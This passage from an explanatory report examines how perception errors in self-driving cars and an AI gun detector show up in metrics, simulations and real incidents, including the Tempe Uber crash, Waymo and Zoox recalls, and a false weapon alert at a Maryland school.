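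Pham Cong and colleagues use the method to save computing time by examining only the important parts of an image in high resolution. On three driving datasets, the planner chose the same action in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames as it did with a high-resolution view of the whole scene, while the detectors processed only 22% to 27% as many pixels. The method aims to reproduce that action whether it is right or wrong, so it does not help if the high-resolution detector also overlooks a pedestrian.

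### How well detection scores predict simulated collisions

A weighted measure is useful only if it predicts what happens on the road. Researchers test this in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car acts on its own detections and its movements determine what it sees next. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) compared 16 detectors this way. They trained eight designs to find objects in lidar data and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training. Each detector passed its detections to the same planner, which drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA, a driving simulator.

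*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar correlations from an earlier simulation study by the same team. The table compares the two sets of results, with minus signs omitted. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines average precision with the accuracy of each detected object's position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. NDS-USC averages NDS with a measure based on the rule that a box should cover its object and be no farther away than the object is.

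| Measure | Correlation with collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with collisions, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| The same, with nearby objects weighted more | 0.955 | – |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |
| Change in the end point of the path | 0.653 | – |

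Ordinary detection scores predicted collisions fairly well in both studies, and measures that emphasise dangerous position errors did better. Measures based on the planner did worse, although they are closer to the car's behaviour. The exact order is uncertain because, with 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.903 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.97, and one of 0.770 from about 0.44 to 0.92. The detectors also came in pairs with the same design, so they provide less information than 16 independent ones.

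Other features of the study by Schreier and colleagues probably raised the correlations. Half the detectors had received only half the training, and a wide range of quality makes a trend easier to see, as it did for the old and new networks in the ImageNet comparisons. The researchers also computed detection scores from the same drives in which they counted collisions. A developer wants to predict collisions on other roads from scores on an existing dataset, which is harder. Schreier and colleagues also caution that they used only one planner.

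The simulated car received the position of its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so it could never crash by mistaking a red light for a green one. The simulation therefore left out some of the errors for which the label matters most, and the high correlations apply mainly to finding and locating other road users.

We also can't tell from a correlation how many collisions a better detector would prevent. Liao and colleagues tried to estimate this for a junction where roadside sensors help self-driving cars. They assumed 5.48 collisions a year without the sensors and a correlation of −0.8 between detection score and collisions. From these figures they calculated that a gain of 7.5 points in the detection score would reduce collisions to 2.67 a year.

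Liao and colleagues converted the correlation into a slope by multiplying it by the spread in the number of collisions and dividing by the spread in detection scores, which they set at 5 points. For the spread in collisions they used 2.34, the square root of 5.48, which describes how much the yearly count varies by chance, but the formula requires the variation between detectors. If better and worse detectors typically differed by 0.5 collisions a year, the same gain in detection score would prevent 0.6 collisions instead of 2.8. They acknowledge that the analysis relies on strong assumptions.

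### From classifiers to complete driving systems

The analysis by Abrecht and colleagues excludes networks that give one label to a whole image, because driving requires knowing where each object is. A detector can make errors that a classifier can't, such as overlooking an object, placing it too far away or reporting one that doesn't exist. A tracker can also estimate an object's speed incorrectly. An error rate measured on ImageNet or ImageNet-A therefore has no direct counterpart in a car.

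The causes of classifier errors may carry over to detectors better than the error rates do. Detectors also learn from photographs in which some backgrounds and objects occur together, and the tests by Lau and colleagues show that they too make confident errors on clear pictures. Results on classifiers are most relevant to a system that locates a traffic sign, crops it out of the picture and has a second network label it. Even such a system can use several frames, and perhaps a map, to correct the label.

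In end-to-end driving, one model learns to turn sensor data into a planned path. Some of these models still produce a list of objects as an intermediate step. If a model doesn't, there are no wrong labels to count. In the ISO 21448 chain, the output insufficiency is then a faulty path, and testers can discover that the model ignores snow-covered stop signs only by watching where it drives.

SparseDrive is an end-to-end driving model that detects objects. Liao and colleagues changed its training to give more weight to errors on the side of an object nearest to the car. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, but the nuScenes detection score got slightly worse, dropping from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who chose between the two versions by detection score would have picked the one with more collisions. However, the collisions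 were counted by comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, in which other drivers can't react to the car.

Tests with recorded traffic are called open-loop because the model's decisions have no effect on what it sees next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the open-loop scores of eight driving methods on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings, with their closed-loop results in Bench2Drive, where they drive in a simulator. The overall NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress along the route and only 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path was not a useful predictor.

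The low correlation for collisions, 0.45, is hard to interpret because most methods scored close to the maximum on that part of the test and so hardly differed. With only eight methods, it is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. *iPad* (2025) found a negative correlation between open-loop collision scores and closed-loop driving across 20 saved versions of one model. It suggests that this happens because the recorded vehicles don't react as real drivers would.

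In both papers, the closed-loop result measures overall driving, including whether the car completes its route. A model that often stops could have few collisions and still get a low driving score. These correlations therefore don't establish how well an open-loop test predicts collisions. They also concern planned paths, not labels or detections.

### What a simulation assumes about errors

A simulation can produce perception errors by generating artificial sensor data and running a real detector on them, as Schreier and colleagues did. It can also take the true positions of all objects and add errors according to a statistical model, for example by deleting 5% of the pedestrians in each frame. The second method is much faster and lets engineers choose which errors to study.

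The second method can extend the braking table to a whole car and show how long a pedestrian may remain undetected before the car hits him. It can't show how often that happens, because engineers already assume the answer when they choose the error model. Suppose engineers simulate 100 million approaches to a pedestrian, and the car hits him after 13 missed frames. If the model deletes 5% of pedestrians independently in each frame, they will almost certainly see no collisions. If they use the mix from the ten-frame calculation, which has the same average miss rate but always misses 1% of pedestrians, they will see about a million. Engineers need recordings of real pedestrians over many frames to choose between the two models.

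The error model also has to include the right triggering conditions. If a detector misses pedestrians mainly at night in the rain, when the road is slippery and drivers see less, a model that spreads these misses evenly over all conditions will underestimate the danger. Engineers can add the link between misses and conditions once they know about it, but they can't discover it from the simulation.

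Running a real detector on artificial images avoids some of these assumptions but introduces others. Schreier and colleagues tested detectors in the same simulator that had generated their training data, so the detectors encountered only the kinds of vehicle and weather that the simulator's designers had included. Artificial images may also lack the faint patterns and typical backgrounds that a network uses in real photographs, or contain new ones, so the network may fail on different objects. To check this, developers would have to record real scenes, recreate them in the simulator and compare which objects the detector misses in each version.

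## What the records of deployed systems show

Engineers who simulate errors have to assume how often and in which conditions those errors occur. Accident reports and recall filings describe errors that did occur, and some also describe what the rest of the system and the people around it did next. The most detailed record discussed here is of a crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

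On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's data. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the software gave the woman and the paths it predicted for her.

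| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the left lane and standing still, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
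| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

"Pedestrian" was also on the list of labels, but the software never chose it.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. It assumed that an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

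A single position doesn't show which way something is moving. If the woman walked at 1.4 metres per second, two seconds of tracking would have given the software a series of positions stretching 2.8 metres towards the car's lane. Each new label reduced this series to one point, and the software usually went back to predicting that she was standing still.

The changing labels explain only part of the failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle" and the woman would have walked about 1.5 metres, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Even the right label might not have helped immediately, because the software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. To predict that they would cross, it had to use their measured movement, and it could do so only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB found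 that the design did not account for people who cross between junctions.

Chance may have influenced when the labels changed, as it does when two logits are nearly tied. The missing goal was a systematic fault that would have affected anyone crossing there. Repeated observations normally help correct unstable labels, but this software discarded the earlier observations each time the label changed.

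The crash is also weak evidence about image classifiers, because the first label came from radar and all the others from lidar. The woman becomes visible in the recording from the car's forward camera only about two seconds before impact.

### Braking and supervision in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and let the braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, which it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. Radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the software had about 3.5 seconds in which a correct prediction would have let the car stop in time within those limits.

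Uber's software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber worried about false alarms, it had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the system's limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

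According to the Tempe police, the car could decelerate at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had braked this hard from the moment of the emergency, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, and it had about 22 metres available. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Volvo, which built the car, had equipped it with its own automatic emergency braking. This system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

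Uber relied mainly on the vehicle's operator to handle emergencies. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators contributed. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

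The official cause of the best-documented case, an Uber crash involving a pedestrian, was not a wrong label. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing between junctions, and braked without the one-second delay. Uber simulated the crash with the new software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and braked in time. The simulation covered one crash that the engineers had already studied closely, so it doesn't show how many others the changes would prevent.

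### Thirteen entries into construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled 3,871 of its driverless robotaxis. Waymo owns the fleet, so the recall meant updating the software. The company's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States.

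In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes one passenger who recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up.

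Independent accidents would rarely cluster like this. If 13 entries fell at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more falling on the same day would be about 1 in 2 million. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that period, which makes clustering more likely. But even if its cars had used freeways on only ten days, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

A shared trigger explains the clusters much better. The cars ran the same software, so a road layout that caused an error in one car could cause the same error in another. This makes it a common-cause failure. Waymo stated in its filing that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

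The filing doesn't state how many Waymo cars passed the same closures correctly, so the clusters don't show how reliably the closures triggered the error. If eight cars reached the Bay Area construction and seven drove in, the software failed there almost every time. If 700 reached it and seven drove in, the software handled it correctly 99% of the time, and the failures may have depended on small differences in traffic or viewing angle. The errors would count as systematic in both cases, as long as entries were much rarer elsewhere, but engineers would look for different causes.

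The filing also leaves open whether perception was at fault in the Bay Area entries. Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, but for the Bay Area it says that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the cones but its planner rated another hazard as worse, even a perfect classifier would not have prevented the entry.

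Waymo's remedy covered both possibilities. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The last change reduces the harm from uncertain labels because the car no longer needs a confident detection to slow down. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, which makes the fleet less dependent on reading signs but doesn't help with unannounced closures.

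Waymo resumed freeway service on 25 June and finished installing the update on 29 June. Less than five months later, California barred its cars from freeways after they again entered construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed two more recalls on 19 November, one of them over closed freeway lanes. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's (2026) *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

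*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car-enthusiast website AutoSpies, says the filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Either the June update did not fully correct the fault, or closed lanes can trigger more than one fault. Training on unusual poses had a similarly narrow effect in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues.

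### Smoke at a fire scene

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026 after one incident, in which nobody was hurt. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters put out traffic cones, which had been missing until then.

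Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Like Waymo's "and/or", this wording covers both perception and planning. The car eventually reacted to something, but Zoox doesn't specify in the filing whether that was the smoke or an object behind it. Smoke is difficult for a system built around objects because it has no fixed outline and a car can drive through thin smoke safely.

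Zoox searched its records for similar events and found none. One event isn't enough to show a statistical pattern, but Zoox treated the fault as systematic in the safety engineer's sense, because every car had the same software and could be expected to fail in the same conditions. It had updated the whole fleet by 15 July. The filing doesn't include how often the cars had driven near heavy smoke without trouble, so the error rate in smoke could be anywhere from small to nearly 100%.

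A week before the recall, the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). This behavior may have several technical causes.

### Correct detection followed by a wrong response

Other Waymo recalls concern cars that had detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a fast road and slowed down, but did not always stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Classifying the water or the school bus more accurately would not have corrected either fault.

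The school-bus fault also persisted after a repair. Waymo reported that it had updated all affected cars by November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA later reviewed happened after that date. In November 2026 the agency began to examine whether the remedy for 2,895 vehicles had been adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

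The other recall of November 2026 followed a crash at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The car had evidently recognized the signal but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had also lost information it already had, but for a different reason.

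### A gun alert over a bag of crisps

The error at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, is more like an image classifier's. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches pictures from 9,500 security cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student sitting outside with friends after football practice. Police pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. The Baltimore Banner reports that they found only a bag of crisps.

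People had corrected the error before the police were involved. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

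Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, and did not notice the cancellation until after the police had searched the grounds. According to the Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that enlarging the picture on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general recommended a review of how many people receive alerts, and twice-yearly training for school executives and police.

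A spokesperson for the vendor, Omnilert, said the false alarm occurred because the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the bag did not set off the alarm, and pointed instead to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. Both explanations come from looking at the picture afterwards. Testing them would require changing the lighting, the item or the hand while keeping the rest of the picture the same, and then running the detector again.

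Allen's grandfather believes that the software flagged Allen because he is Black. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software doesn't consider race. But a detector can make more errors on one racial group without having race as an input, just as a classifier can fail on snowy signs without a label for snow. Testers could settle the question by comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

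The inspector general's report comes closest to giving a false-alarm rate. It states that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At best, this figure measures how often an alert is right, not how often the detector errs on a picture. Suppose there were 3,000 alerts in two years, and each camera supplied one picture a second for ten hours a day, 180 days a year. The detector would then have raised one alert per 40 million pictures, yet at least 2,970 alerts would not have needed the police. As with warnings about unfamiliar objects, most alerts are false because guns in schools are so rare.

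Such a system therefore needs human review. At Kenwood the review worked within two minutes, but the alert had also gone to people who were not responsible for reviewing it, and one of them acted on it.

About two weeks later, the software reported a possible gun at another school in the county, Parkville High School, and police searched it and found no threat, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The opposite error had happened in January 2025, when an Omnilert system failed to detect the weapon used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to a story carried by ArcaMax. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms like the one at Kenwood but make missed weapons more likely.

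### Crash rates and human drivers

Descriptions of failures can't show whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo, quoted in The Straits Times, claims that its technology outperforms statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries.

The strength of this claim depends on details the statement omits, such as how many miles the cars drove and which human drivers Waymo compared them with. A fair comparison requires people driving in the same cities, on the same kinds of road and at similar times, and the same definition of a crash. Police records omit minor collisions that nobody reported, whereas a company's cars can record every contact, so taking the human figures from police records would make robotaxis look less safe than they are. Robotaxis would look safer than they are if the human figures included snowy roads or freeways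 that they avoid. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent analysis of the same data would carry more weight.

The safety claim can be true and the recalls still justified. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, while robotaxis have 400 near closed lanes and 1 elsewhere. If 1 mile in 10,000 is near a closed lane, robotaxis would have about 1.04 injury crashes per million miles overall. That is about a quarter of the human rate, even though their rate near closed lanes would be a hundred times the human rate.

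Crash rates are also slow to reveal such a weakness. The eleven incidents AutoSpies lists for the autumn of 2026 caused no collisions, so they add nothing to Waymo's crash rate. But if the entries were independent, eleven without a collision are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a collision probability of up to 24% per entry. The same arithmetic makes rare deaths hard to measure by test mileage, and here there are far fewer trials.

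Most crashes in such statistics may have little to do with perception. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode over about a year and a half. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, and the test car struck something in two. No one could have learned from those totals that the software couldn't predict the path of someone crossing between junctions.

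### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that a perception error can contribute to serious harm, and the Tempe case also shows how. They can't show how often this happens, because the records seldom include the number of similar situations that the system handled correctly. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB doesn't report how many people crossed in front of the cars at night, which would be a more relevant number.

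Only the Tempe report includes the system's labels over time. The recall filings describe defects in a sentence or two, and both Waymo and Zoox left the form's cause field blank. Without the labels, outsiders can't tell whether a car failed to recognise a closure, recognised it too late, or recognised it and drove in anyway. The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, although regulators can question them.

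Information about weapon detectors is even harder to obtain. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) is part of a two-year study of the systems in the state's schools. State law protects details about individual schools, so the study's published reports will omit them, and researchers can't use those reports to compare false-alarm rates between schools.

Whether an error becomes public depends heavily on its consequences. The Kenwood alert became national news because police drew their guns, while the thousands of cancelled alerts left no public trace. Missed weapons are even harder to count. The failure at Antioch became known because of the shooting, but if a student carries a gun past a camera and nobody notices, there is no record of it.

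Systematic errors are also overrepresented in incident reports. Suppose a fleet's detectors make 10,000 errors a day, and all but 100 disappear in the next frame. If only persistent errors affect the driving, every report will describe one of those 100, and a reader would conclude that nearly all errors are systematic, when the true share is 1%. ImageNet-A was produced by the same kind of selection, except that here the rest of the system acts as the filter. The selected errors are the important ones for safety, but their share of incidents can't serve as an estimate of their share of all errors.

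### Whether anyone could have predicted the failures

No public benchmark result appears to have indicated any of these failures in advance. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet date from 2019, after the Tempe crash, and both test labels for single objects. Recognizing a closed lane depends on how cones, signs and lane markings are arranged, and the school-bus fault concerned when to drive on. Waymo's engineers would have learned little about either problem from a score on these datasets.

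Research on classifiers anticipated the general pattern. Metzen and colleagues found errors that appeared only when several ordinary properties occurred together, as with the orange minivan in the snow. A person walking beside a bicycle, at night and away from a crosswalk, is also an ordinary sight made up of less common parts. But predicting that some unusual combination will cause an error is much easier than identifying which one will.

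Uber's operators in Tempe told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing between junctions, and their training included motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians. People at Uber therefore knew about these encounters without a benchmark, but the company had prepared only its operators for them, not its software. Its engineers could have collected recordings of the encounters and checked the paths the software predicted for the pedestrians, which would have required far less driving than waiting for a crash.

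Earlier failures were the clearest warnings of later ones. The Phoenix entries came a month before those in the Bay Area, and both came months before the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. School-bus violations continued after a recall for the same behaviour. Developers can turn each reported failure into a test, but the test has to include closures and buses that engineers have not already used to correct the software. An update made to fix the original thirteen entries will probably pass a test that replays only those entries, even if it would fail at a new closure.
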